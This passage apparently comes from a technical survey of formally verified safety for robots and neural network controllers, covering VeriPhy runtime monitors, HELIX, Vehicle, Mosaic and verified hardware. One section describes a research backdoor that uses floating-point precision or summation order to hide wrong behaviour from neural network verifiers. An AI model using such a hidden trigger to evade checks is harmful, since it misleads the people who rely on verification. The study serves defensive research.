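The last condition prevents the untrusted controller from passing the test by changing the distance reading. The full version also checks that the constants V and ε are not negative. If the test fails, the program sets the speed to 0 instead of sending the controller's decision to the motors.

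The second formula, the plant monitor, tests whether the physical world has behaved as the proof assumed. The model predicts an exact new distance of d − vt⁺, but real sensors would almost never match it exactly, so the monitor tests the invariant instead:

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

The monitor's test is loose. If the robot is 40 centimetres away and drives at full speed for 200 milliseconds, the model predicts a new distance of 35 centimetres, but the monitor accepts any reading of at least 0.5 centimetres. It would accept the reading if someone dropped a box 1 centimetre in front of the robot. This is safe in the model, because the controller monitor then requires a stop and the robot stops at once.

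Bohrer and colleagues use the term "sandbox" for the untrusted controller, the two monitors and the fallback together. They prove that d stays at or above 0 in every run of the sandbox that passes the plant monitor.

### From real numbers to machine words

The sandbox still calculates with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The largest 32-bit signed integer is 2,147,483,647, and on many processors adding 1 to it gives a large negative number. If the required distance εV overflowed in this way, the test d ≥ εV would pass at any distance.

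VeriPhy replaces each real number with an interval, a pair of 32-bit integers that lie below and above it. If a result is too large for 32 bits, the program substitutes infinity. A comparison can be true, false or unknown. For example, if x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1, then "x is less than x + y" is unknown, because y might be 0. The sandbox treats an unknown result from the controller monitor as a failure and stops the robot. An unknown result from the plant monitor counts as a violation.

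The robot's units suit this arithmetic. Multiplying speed in millimetres per second by time in milliseconds gives distance in micrometres, so εV is exactly 250 × 220 = 55,000. The longest distance in the experiments, 75 centimetres, needs only 20 bits when stored in micrometres.

In the last steps, Bohrer and colleagues generate the machine code by implementing the sandbox in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler is proven to produce machine code that does what the source program specifies. They divide the proof among three theorem provers.

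| Step | What the proof carries over | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The distance stays at or above 0 | KeYmaera X |
| Sandbox with monitors and fallback | The same, in every run that passes the plant monitor | KeYmaera X |
| Interval arithmetic | A test that is true for the machine words is true for the real numbers they stand for | Isabelle/HOL |
| CakeML program | The program's behaviour is one the sandbox allows | HOL4 |
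| Machine code for ARM or x64 processors | The code behaves like the CakeML program, unless it runs out of memory | HOL4, through the CakeML compiler's proof |

A definition could change meaning when it moves from one prover to another. To reduce this risk, Bohrer and colleagues made KeYmaera X export its proofs as data and wrote a second checker, which they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. The largest sandbox proofs have about 200,000 steps, and rechecking the robot's proof takes 6.5 seconds. But they translated the checker's definitions into HOL4 by hand, and the checker accepts the arithmetic facts in each proof without checking them. The trusted computing base therefore includes the translation and the arithmetic solver, along with the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 and a small program that reads the exported proofs.

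### The conditions on the final theorem

The proof ends with a corollary about the running machine code. When the program stops, there is a real physical state that matches the values in its memory, and in that state d ≥ 0. This requires the program to start in a state that satisfies the model's assumptions and to stop eventually, for instance when the battery runs down. The other conditions concern the hardware and the surroundings. Bohrer and colleagues describe their robot, a GoPiGo3, in enough detail to compare it with these conditions. The GoPiGo3 is an inexpensive kit built around a Raspberry Pi computer.

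| Condition | Situation on the test robot |
|---|---|
| The plant monitor reports no violation | Depends on what happens in front of the robot and on each cycle finishing within 220 milliseconds; measured cycles took 180 to 220 |
| Sensor readings equal the true values | Errors of up to 3 centimetres, and a detection rate of about 94 percent |
| The drivers match their specification | Unproved C code, which reaches the distance sensor through a Python driver |
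| The program has enough memory | It clears unused memory every cycle, and otherwise may exit with an error |
| The untrusted controller cannot alter the sandbox's memory | Assumed |
| The processor follows its specification | Assumed |

The sensing condition is false for this robot. If the true distance is 4 centimetres and the sensor reads 7, the controller monitor allows full speed, and the robot can cover 5.5 centimetres before the next check. The researchers compensated with a safety margin of about 3 centimetres. They also adjusted the readings for the 2.5 centimetres the robot needs to stop from full speed, so that it would behave more like the model, which stops instantly. These measures are sensible, but the theorem does not cover them. The intervals offer a way to include them. A reading of 7 could enter the program as "between 4 and 10", and the comparison with 5.5 would then be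 unknown and stop the robot. VeriPhy's proof instead treats each reading as exact.

A missed obstacle is worse than an inaccurate reading. If the laser passes over a box and the sensor reports the wall behind it, 2 metres away, the controller monitor allows full speed. The plant monitor also accepts the reading, because it rejects only distances that are too short. The robot can then hit the box without either monitor reporting anything. Bohrer and colleagues don't specify whether the 6 percent of misses are scattered or come from particular kinds of obstacle. A scattered miss affects one control cycle, but the monitors give no protection against a surface that the sensor never detects.

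### Runs with the robot and in simulation

In the experiments, the robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight toward it at constant speeds between 10 and 25 centimetres per second. Bohrer and colleagues tried two untrusted controllers. One stopped by itself when driving was no longer safe, and the other jumped to full speed near the obstacle.

The sandbox handled the faulty controller as the theorem predicts. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, inside the 5.5-centimetre limit, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. The model ignores braking distance, so in the model the robot would have stopped at 4.6 centimetres. The 2-centimetre difference is the distance the robot needed to brake. The robot also followed an obstacle that moved away, stopping close to the obstacle's final position, and stopped before reaching one that approached.

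The simulations added disturbances that the researchers could not easily create in the corridor. With small sensor errors, the plant monitor reported no violations and the robot remained safe. Large errors and a "malicious" obstacle that moved against the robot both triggered plant violations, and the fallback then tried to stop the robot. According to the paper's text, the fallback "ensured safety in simulation", but according to the caption of the simulation plot, the environment caused a collision in the runs with plant violations. Both may be true if "safety" only means that the robot did not drive into the obstacle, but the paper doesn't define it that way. The caption fits the theorem better, since the theorem guarantees nothing once the plant monitor has reported a violation.

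The paper plots runs of the robot but does not report a success rate over many trials. The runs show that the sandbox works on inexpensive hardware without constantly stopping the robot, but they are too few to show how often the sandbox's assumptions would fail in a busy corridor.

### Why detecting a violation is weaker than preventing one

The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors, so discarding a bad command prevents it from having any effect. The plant monitor checks sensor readings, which describe motion that has already happened.

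Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove one theorem for bad commands and another for physical violations. The first shows that a fallback keeps the machine within its safety invariant if it replaces a bad command before the command takes effect. The second requires the fallback to act from the moment the violation begins, but the sensors reveal the violation only later. They contrast this with ordinary software, which can often detect an error, suspend the operation and try something else, whereas a machine cannot go back to the moment before the error.

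Suppose an obstacle moves towards the test robot at 50 centimetres per second. With the robot at full speed, the gap closes at 75 centimetres per second, or 16.5 centimetres in one 220-millisecond cycle. At a distance of 10 centimetres, the controller monitor still allows full speed because its rule assumes a stationary obstacle. They collide after about 130 milliseconds, before the sensor takes its next reading. The plant monitor correctly reports that the model was wrong, but only after the collision.

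The plant monitor is also loose, which adds to the problem. At full speed, with cycles of 180 to 220 milliseconds, its distance threshold v(ε − t⁺) is between 0 and 1 centimetre, so it reports a violation only when almost no measured distance is left. The adjustment for braking leaves some extra room in front of a stationary obstacle, but an approaching obstacle can use up that room. After a violation, VeriPhy leaves its control loop and calls recovery code that the engineer must provide and that nobody has proved correct.

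One remedy is to include the likely violations in the model. Mitsch and Platzer do this for actuators by assuming that a command's real effect is within some tolerance Δ of the command. For the robot in the corridor, a tolerance of 2 centimetres per second would raise the minimum distance for driving from 5.5 to about 5.9 centimetres. Also allowing for a sensor error of up to 3 centimetres would raise it to about 8.9. The theorem would then cover wheel slip and inaccurate readings up to those limits, but the robot would stop earlier. Mitsch and Platzer point out that this makes monitoring harder, because the program can't measure the true speed or distance and has to infer from other readings whether the errors stayed within those limits.

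It also helps to predict whether the machine will remain safe until the next cycle, as a third monitor in Mitsch and Platzer's slides on *ModelPlex* does. But every such prediction comes from a model, and some assumptions show no sign of being wrong until they fail. Zheng and colleagues note that not every verified property can be monitored at run time. For example, while a robot is cruising, its distance readings contain no information about whether its brakes will work.

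### A moving obstacle and floating-point numbers

Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues (2026), in *HELIX*, consider VeriPhy the closest earlier work to their own. Their example is also a monitor for a ground robot, but its formula allows for braking, acceleration and a moving obstacle. The robot may proceed only if its distance from the obstacle is greater than

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

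In this formula, v is the robot's speed, b its braking rate, A its maximum acceleration, ε the time between checks and V the obstacle's maximum speed. (In VeriPhy, V was the robot's own top speed.) The first term is the braking distance, the second is how far the obstacle moves while the robot brakes, and the rest covers the time until the next check. An earlier proof in KeYmaera X showed that a robot obeying the formula never hits anything while moving, although an obstacle can still run into a stationary robot.

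For the factory robot and the approaching person in the previous section, the formula requires 0.25 + 0.8 + 0.15 = 1.2 metres if the robot does not accelerate. This matches the safe separation calculated there, whereas the factory rule required only 0.53 metres.

HELIX compiles this formula to LLVM IR, a low-level language that many compilers use as an intermediate step, and proves the translation correct in the Coq theorem prover. The compiled program uses 64-bit floating-point numbers, which are rounded to about 16 significant digits, so its answers sometimes differ from those of the exact formula. Zaliva and colleagues allow the program to stop the robot unnecessarily, but never to let the robot proceed when the exact formula would stop it.

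To ensure this, they calculate the largest possible rounding error on each side of the comparison. With speeds of up to 20 metres per second and coordinates within 5 kilometres of the origin, the errors are at most 2 × 10⁻¹³ and 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ metres. The program lets the robot proceed only if it has at least the sum of these errors, 1.11 × 10⁻¹² metres, to spare. This margin is much less than the width of an atom. The proof has to account for rounding, but at this precision rounding hardly affects the robot. VeriPhy's robot had sensor errors of up to 3 centimetres, about 27 billion times the margin.

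That can change on cheaper processors with less precise arithmetic. *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) calculates a controller's worst rounding error as 0.146 in 16-bit arithmetic and 0.0000174 in 32-bit, which is more than 8,000 times smaller. These bounds also assume that the controller's inputs are exact. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) first proves a property of a control program as if the computer used real numbers, then repeats the verification with a bound on the floating-point error.

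HELIX goes further than VeriPhy by producing code that is optimised for speed and uses the floating-point arithmetic common in control software, but it stops short of VeriPhy's guarantee because no verified compiler yet translates its output from LLVM IR into machine code. Its theorem also covers only the calculation of one yes-or-no answer, not the loop that reads the sensors, runs the untrusted controller and applies the brakes. The proof took about 80,000 lines of Coq for a compiled monitor of 368 lines. Much of the proof is reusable, but each new application still needs its own error analysis and some manual work to join the pieces.

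### Other routes from model to code

*Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a summary of the VeriPhy project, reports tests on a simulated vehicle as well as the real robot. In 2019 the researchers published a version for robots that follow a series of waypoints, and they later developed a new logical foundation for a wider range of models. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same logic and monitors to a car with a neural controller.

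Other projects use different programming languages. Wang, Zhan and Gao (2024), in *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes*, prove the correctness of a translation from models with differential equations into concurrent C programs, and try it on a cruise-control system. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) starts from existing code. In its example, a Java program drives a car towards a stop sign. One prover checks the code, including integer overflow, KeYmaera X handles the car's motion, and the new logic joins the two proofs. *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types* (2024) writes safety conditions into the types of an executable program, so the type checker can reject unsafe programs and there is no separate model to translate. An earlier version of this system included a verified controller that keeps a robot from colliding.

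NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. Copilot translates the monitors into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (2026) argues that before engineers can rely on the compiled code in a safety case, they need evidence that it does what the monitor specifies. Research relevant to VeriPhy's condition on drivers includes *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (Zhao, 2025), which presents work on proving an Ethernet driver correct using a language with a verified compiler. A similar proof for VeriPhy's distance sensor could show that the driver passes on the sensor's output unchanged, though not that the output is accurate.

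### A proved model beside a real driving system

This approach is hardest to apply to software that nobody designed for proof, such as Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) covers the part of Autoware that steers and accelerates the car along a planned path. The real controller is too complicated to prove directly, so Ishii proved properties of a simpler model in KeYmaera X. The model's car stays close to an arc leading to its next target point and, if it reaches that point, does so at an acceptable speed. From suitable states, it can also always reach the target. The proofs don't cover pedestrians or other traffic.

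Ishii then ran Autoware in two simulators on 163 driving tasks, using a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, and checked afterwards whether its behaviour had stayed within the model's constraints. Each task produced several shorter stretches of driving, each ending at a target point. The results below are for a position tolerance of 0.2 metres and a speed tolerance of 0.8 metres per second.

| Result for each stretch of driving | Simple simulator | Detailed physics simulator |
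|---|---|---|
| Started outside the model's assumptions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Kept every constraint and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Kept every constraint but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a constraint but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a constraint and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The zeros are encouraging because the car reached its target whenever it behaved like the model. But the proof did not cover about 16 percent of the stretches in the simple simulator and 23 percent in the detailed one. In some of these, acceleration reached as much as 2.5 metres per second squared, although the model allowed only 1.5 and the controller was set to limit its commands to 1. The percentages also exclude 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in the detailed one that produced no log because planning or control failed.

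A broken constraint means that the theorem did not apply, but the car was not necessarily in danger. Ishii's monitor analysed recordings, so it could not have intervened in any of these cases. He considers it fast enough to run while the car is driving, but leaves using it to enforce safety to future work.

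## Proofs that include a neural network controller

Neural networks are even harder to reason about by hand than Autoware's controller, because they consist of thousands or billions of learned numbers, none of which represents a speed or a distance. But specialised programs can search all the inputs of a small network for a violation of a stated condition. If engineers choose the condition well, a search that finds no violation completes a proof about the whole machine.

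In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) divide the safety proof for a system with a neural network controller into two statements. They write the system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software around it and W is a model of the physical world. Φ is the safety property the system should have, and ψ is a condition on the network alone.

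1. ψ(N): the network satisfies the condition.
2. For every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f))): any controller that satisfies the condition keeps the system safe.

Together, these two statements imply Φ(W(S(N))). In the language of contracts, ψ is the network's guarantee. An automatic network verifier proves the first statement. The second doesn't depend on the network's inner workings, so engineers can prove it in an interactive theorem prover, where a person guides the proof and software checks every step.

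### A car in a crosswind

In the main example, a car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while the wind pushes it sideways. Its position p, measured from the centre line, must stay between −3 and 3. In each time step:

- The wind speed w changes by at most 1.
- The car moves sideways by v + w, where v is its own sideways velocity.
- A sensor reports the new position with an error of at most 0.25.
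- The network receives this reading, x, and the previous one, y, and the software adds the network's output N(x, y) to v.

The condition ψ is

if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

The expression 2x − y equals x + (x − y), which is roughly where the car will be after one more step if it keeps drifting at the same rate. The network's output must change the velocity enough to bring this predicted position within 1.25 metres of the centre line. For example, if the previous reading was 1.5 and the current one is 2, the prediction is 2.5, so the output must be between −3.75 and −1.25.

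We can use the invariant |p + v + w| < 2 to prove that every such controller keeps the car on the road. The sum p + v + w is the car's next position if the wind stays the same. A change in the wind can shift that position by at most 1 metre, so the car ends up within 3 metres of the centre.

Each step also has to preserve the invariant. Let p′, v′ and w′ be the values after a step. The car has moved by v + w′, so v + w′ = p′ − p, and therefore

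p′ + v′ + w′ = p′ + v + N(x, y) + w′ = N(x, y) + 2p′ − p

The condition ψ limits the same expression, with sensor readings in place of the true positions. Sensor errors can change its value by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the total stays below 1.25 + 0.75 = 2. The invariant holds at the start, when the car is in the centre and its sideways velocity and the wind speed are both 0.

The argument works for any number of steps, so the guarantee is infinite-horizon. Other tools calculate which states a machine can reach one step at a time and, according to Daggitt and colleagues, rarely get past a few hundred steps.

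The bounds leave no slack, because 1.25, 0.75 and 1 add up to exactly half the width of the road. If the sensor error could reach 0.3, the same calculation would allow the car to be 3.15 metres from the centre, and the proof would fail. The model also puts no limit on the wind speed or the car's sideways velocity. If the wind strengthens by 1 in each of 50 steps, the car has to steer into it at a sideways speed of about 50, which may be far more than its tyres allow.

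Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, first proved this example for a network with more than 20,000 nodes. Earlier networks inside interactive theorem provers had as few as 10 or 20. The verifier Marabou searched for readings within the allowed range that made N(x, y) + 2x − y at least 1.25 or at most −1.25, and found none. The researchers admit that the network's size is "complete overkill". The formula N(x, y) = y − 2x satisfies the condition perfectly, so this controller doesn't need a network, but the example shows how to join the two proofs.

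### Joining the proofs with Vehicle

Engineers who prove the two statements in different tools can easily prove them about slightly different things. The car's network, for example, takes inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, so the software first converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8. A range of −3.25 to 3.25 metres in the theorem prover becomes 0.094 to 0.906 in the network verifier. In a later paper on *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) use "embedding gap" to mean the lack of a practical method for linking proofs across such conversions.

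Their solution is Vehicle, a language in which the engineer writes ψ once, in metres. Its compiler translates ψ into three forms: a training objective that penalises violations, queries for Marabou, and a statement for the theorem prover. The training objective matters because networks often fail to learn such conditions from data alone. The 2026 version works with four theorem provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra), and the researchers proved the car's safety in each.

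The theorem prover doesn't check the first statement, ψ(N). Rocq and Imandra accept it as an axiom, and Isabelle/HOL treats it as a named assumption. Marabou and the Vehicle compiler are therefore part of the trusted computing base, along with the theorem prover. A mistake in Marabou or the compiler could lead to a formally valid safety proof for an unsafe network. With Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can check the current network file against a stored fingerprint of the verified one, but the links to Isabelle/HOL and Imandra don't yet support this.

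Daggitt and colleagues consider a mistranslation unlikely because Vehicle's language is small. They also hope to use verifiers that output a proof for the theorem prover to check. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) moves toward this by defining a network's meaning inside the theorem prover Lean, which then checks certificates from outside verifiers against that definition. The proof does not cover the code that runs networks on graphics processors.

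### A device that doses an antibiotic

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues used Vehicle and Rocq to prove that a device giving the antibiotic vancomycin never causes an overdose in their model. The drug's concentration in the blood changes continuously, whereas the crosswind model moves in discrete steps. The device's neural network receives the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose.

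The model treats the body as a single container of blood. At time t after a dose D, that dose contributes a concentration of

C(D, t) = D·k_a / (V(k_a − k_e)) × (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t))

where V is the blood volume and k_a and k_e are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The contribution rises to a peak at time t* = ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e) and then declines. If the current concentration is c, the condition on the network is

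c + C(N(c), t*) ≤ C_safe

with the patient's other data held fixed. For example, if the safe limit is 40 units and the blood already contains 25, the new dose may add at most 15 at its peak.

The proof requires the device to wait at least t* between doses. When it gives a new dose, every earlier dose has therefore passed its peak, and its contribution can only fall. The total concentration never exceeds the concentration at that moment plus the new dose's peak, and ψ keeps this sum within the limit. Induction extends the result to any number of doses, and the theorem also covers every moment between them. The researchers believe this is the first infinite-horizon proof in a general-purpose theorem prover for a continuous system with a neural controller.

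The guarantee is one-sided, because a network that always chose a dose of zero would also satisfy it. The researchers trained their network, which has hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes, to show that a network could meet the condition. They give no evidence that its doses would cure an infection.

The guarantee also covers only patients within the verified ranges, which include temperatures from 36.5 to 40 degrees and weights up to 100 kilograms. Even for these patients, k_e is constant in the model. If a patient's kidneys start to fail, the body eliminates the drug more slowly, and the real concentration could exceed the limit. In the proof, the network also receives the exact concentration from the model, but a real device would have to measure or estimate it.

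### Collision avoidance advice for aircraft

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, get ψ from an existing proof. They start with a control strategy that someone has already proved safe in differential dynamic logic, the logic behind VeriPhy. ModelPlex again turns the strategy into a controller monitor. But instead of testing each decision while the machine is running, Teuber and colleagues check in advance that the network passes in every state that satisfies the strategy's invariant:

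invariant → controller monitor

If this holds, the strategy's infinite-horizon guarantee also covers the network. A network that always passes the check never needs a fallback to override it, but engineers must repeat the check each time they retrain the network.

These formulas often contain squares and products, because stopping distance depends on the square of speed. But most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues criticise Vehicle for the same restriction. Their algorithm, Mosaic, encloses each curved boundary between straight lines and passes the resulting linear problems to an ordinary verifier.

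This approximation can produce false alarms, so Mosaic checks possible counterexamples against the original formula. This check can be exact because the networks use ReLU nodes, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which nodes have positive inputs, the network reduces to a linear function.

The main test used neural networks proposed for vertical collision avoidance, from research connected with the FAA's ACAS X programme. The networks advise a pilot to climb, descend, not climb or not descend, to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The previous advice determines which network is used next, and each network has six layers of 45 nodes. The test covered every case in which the other aircraft flies level, within set limits on height difference, climb rate and time to closest approach.

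| Previous advice | Result | Total time (hours) | Counterexample regions | First one found after (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | None | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | None | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 2 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 5 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 58 |
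| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 22 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 83 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 32 |

In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then changes the instruction to a descent at that rate, which leads to a near collision 6 seconds later. The number of regions does not show how often such cases would occur in flight, since a region can be tiny or contain situations that rarely arise.

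The two safe results exclude the advice "clear of conflict", so they don't show that a network is correct when it gives that advice. A less exhaustive search with climbing and descending intruders also found counterexamples for these two networks. Nor do the two results give the whole system an infinite-horizon guarantee, because the system switches between networks. If the "do not climb" network advises a descent, a different network determines the next advice, and six of the eight networks failed.

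The same paper also shows how a proof can find problems that testing misses. The researchers trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in changing winds, and it performed very well on average. Verification then showed that the network was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it could fail in certain unlikely gusts.

### Strategies that fail under tiny errors

A network can only be as safe as the control strategy its condition comes from, and some strategies that have been proved safe are safe only if they are executed perfectly. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows this with a variant of VeriPhy's robot. At distance p from a wall, the robot may choose any speed v ≥ 0 for which Tv ≤ p, where T is the longest time between decisions. The robot never hits the wall if the arithmetic is exact.

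Now suppose the robot's real speed can differ slightly from the one it chooses. If it chooses a speed of 0 when it is 10 centimetres from the wall but creeps forward at 1 millimetre per second, it reaches the wall after 100 seconds. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because the robot cannot back away. VeriPhy's model would have the same weakness if "stop" did not mean a speed of exactly 0. In practice, friction usually holds a stopped wheel in place, but a hovering drone can drift.

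The repair is to let the robot reverse and to choose v so that

p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0

where δ is the largest possible speed error. At the wall, the robot now has to back away at a speed of at least δ. The researchers proved that this strategy tolerates any δ up to half the robot's top speed.

They define robustness as a game between two players, Demon and Angel. Demon chooses an action that the strategy allows, and Angel then adds the worst error within the stated limits. The strategy is robust if Demon can always choose an action that stays safe. A network might still choose an allowed action that those errors could make unsafe, so the researchers also check that every action it chooses stays safe under every permitted error.

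The adaptive cruise control strategy from the 2024 paper failed the test for robustness. It kept a car safe as long as full braking would avoid a crash, but this assumed that the brakes would deliver exactly the maximum force. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the strategy, proved it again and then verified the network with an error allowance, which took 9.3 minutes instead of 2. Verification with the error allowance also succeeded for the two safe collision avoidance networks, taking 27 minutes instead of 19 for "do not climb" and 19 instead of 16 for "do not descend".

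The allowance also determines how precise the chip's arithmetic has to be. A tool called Daisy generates code for fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, and guarantees a limit on the rounding error. For a simple robot controller with an allowance of 0.25, numbers of at most 17 bits were enough, and the calculation took 30 clock cycles, compared with 68 for 32-bit numbers. The gains were much smaller for the real networks, where adjusting the precision of individual numbers reduced the number of bits by 2 to 6 percent and left the running time almost unchanged.

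Teuber and colleagues describe the method as a "complete end-to-end solution". The method goes further than most because one error limit connects the physical model to the generated code. But a commercial compiler turns that code into a circuit for a programmable chip, and nobody has proved the compiler correct. The clock-cycle counts also come from the compiler, not from measurements on a running chip.

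### When the deployed network computes something else

Most neural networks run on floating-point arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent 16,777,216 exactly but not 16,777,217, so adding 1 to the first gives 16,777,216 again. The order of operations therefore matters:

- 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0
- 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1

With 64-bit numbers, both calculations give 1. A network adds thousands of products, and a graphics processor splits these sums among many circuits. The order of addition can depend on the chip, the software library and even how many inputs the processor handles together.

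Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to hide harmful behaviour from verifiers. They added a small detector to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The detector performs a sum like the ones above, whose result depends on the precision or the order of operations. Under the conditions they chose, the detector makes the network give wrong answers.

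One such network was 98.11 percent accurate with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 percent accurate with 32-bit numbers. Another was 98.11 percent accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11 percent accurate when it processed one at a time on the same graphics processor with the same software.

The researchers then tested ten verifier configurations, including several leading tools. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision. Of the three backdoors that depend on the order of addition, all ten caught the easiest, four caught the next, and none caught the hardest, although it was triggered in none of the eight computing environments tested. The verifiers analysed the network as a function of real numbers or under their own arithmetic, so their conclusions did not apply to every machine that might run it.

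The researchers designed these networks to behave differently, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary networks do. The experiment matters most when a network comes from a supplier the buyer doesn't trust. In an ordinary network, rounding can change a decision when two options have nearly equal scores. The collision avoidance networks choose the option with the highest score, so a tiny error could change their advice.

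Rounding also complicates the comparison of verifiers. The annual competition for these tools used to accept counterexamples that were only approximately valid, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both answers could count as correct (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it works exactly on a fixed version of the reference software. The organisers acknowledge that borderline cases could still get different results on another system.

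Szász and colleagues' analysis suggests how to reduce the problem, though they don't offer a practical verifier that solves it. If a machine always adds in the same order, a verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding. Fixed-point arithmetic also helps, because sums of integers don't depend on their order unless they overflow. The code that Daisy generates has this advantage, but the guarantee no longer holds if someone moves the network to a different chip.

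### Larger networks and camera images

The networks in these proofs are tiny by current standards. The collision avoidance networks are the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified by 2024, with 270 ReLU nodes each. The cruise control network has 256 nodes and just over 12,000 parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements, commonly have billions of parameters. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, has about 7 billion, more than 500,000 times as many as the cruise control network.

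Faster computers alone won't close this gap. Each ReLU node is either active or inactive, so a network with N nodes can have up to 2^N linear pieces. For 270 nodes that is about 10⁸¹. Verifiers succeed because they can rule out most combinations of active and inactive nodes without examining each one, but in the worst case the number to examine doubles with each added node. For Mosaic, the worst-case running time grows even faster with the number of inputs. Cruise control has two inputs, while a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528.

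Daggitt and colleagues cite tools that can verify properties of much larger networks, with up to millions of nodes. However, the results for the largest networks usually concern local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the network's answer. For example, a verifier might prove that a network still recognises a pedestrian in a particular image if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by much more than that, and the proof no longer applies.

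Images also make ψ hard to write. The crosswind condition compares positions in metres, and a simple formula converts them into the network's inputs. For a camera-driven robot, an engineer might want the rule "brake if a person is within 2 metres". To express this as a condition on pixels, the engineer would need a formula that determines which images show a person that close, in any clothing, lighting or posture. Engineers use learned perception because they don't have such a formula.

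Zheng and colleagues note that safety requirements concern objects and their spatial relations, not pixels, and recommend an explicit description of the scene between perception and control. The crosswind proof already has a simple description of this kind, the position that its controller receives, and the limit of 0.25 on the sensor error covers all perception errors. Engineers can then write ψ in metres, but they need separate evidence for the error limit, such as the measurements that Peper and colleagues use.

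A vision-language-action model that maps pixels directly to movements has no such boundary, so ψ has no position estimate to refer to. Engineers can still use a run-time monitor with its own sensing.

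## A proof from program to processor, and the faults beneath it

The proofs for VeriPhy's robot and for the neural network controllers assume that the processor carries out each instruction correctly. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) removed that assumption for a much simpler machine, a light bulb switched on and off over a network. Its proof covers the application, the device drivers, the compiler and the processor design. The theorem prover Coq, since renamed Rocq, checks all of it as one theorem.

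### The light bulb's single theorem

*The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a light bulb controlled over a network. An Ethernet card receives packets, a processor reads them from the card, and a relay switches the bulb. The processor uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may build chips for. The team first built the whole device with a commercial microcontroller and ordinary C code. They then replaced the software and the hardware separately with versions defined inside Coq, and showed that the new software worked with the conventional hardware and the new hardware worked with the conventional software.

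The theorem is about a log of the processor's exchanges with the devices attached to it. Each time the program reads from or writes to a device, the log gains an entry with the address and the value. After a fixed start-up sequence, only three patterns may appear, in any order and any number of times:

- The program asks the card for a packet, and there is none.
- The program receives a packet that is not a valid command, and leaves the bulb alone.
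- The program receives a valid command and switches the bulb as instructed.

If the memory initially contains the compiled program, every log that the processor design can produce is the beginning of a log of this form. The theorem doesn't restrict the packets, so it also covers packets an attacker has designed to overflow the program's memory. If such a packet could take over the program and turn on the bulb, the log would contain a switching command with no valid packet before it, which the theorem rules out.

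The proof uses an invariant, much like the proof for VeriPhy's robot. The program runs a start-up function once and then repeats a loop forever. According to mit-plv's *bedrock2*, the project's code repository, the invariant is that the processor is a finite number of steps away from completing a loop iteration in a good state. The start-up function establishes this, every instruction preserves it, and it implies that the log so far is allowed. The language forbids recursion, in which a function calls itself, because its developers want to prove that programs never run out of stack memory. VeriPhy's program, by contrast, could exit with a memory error.

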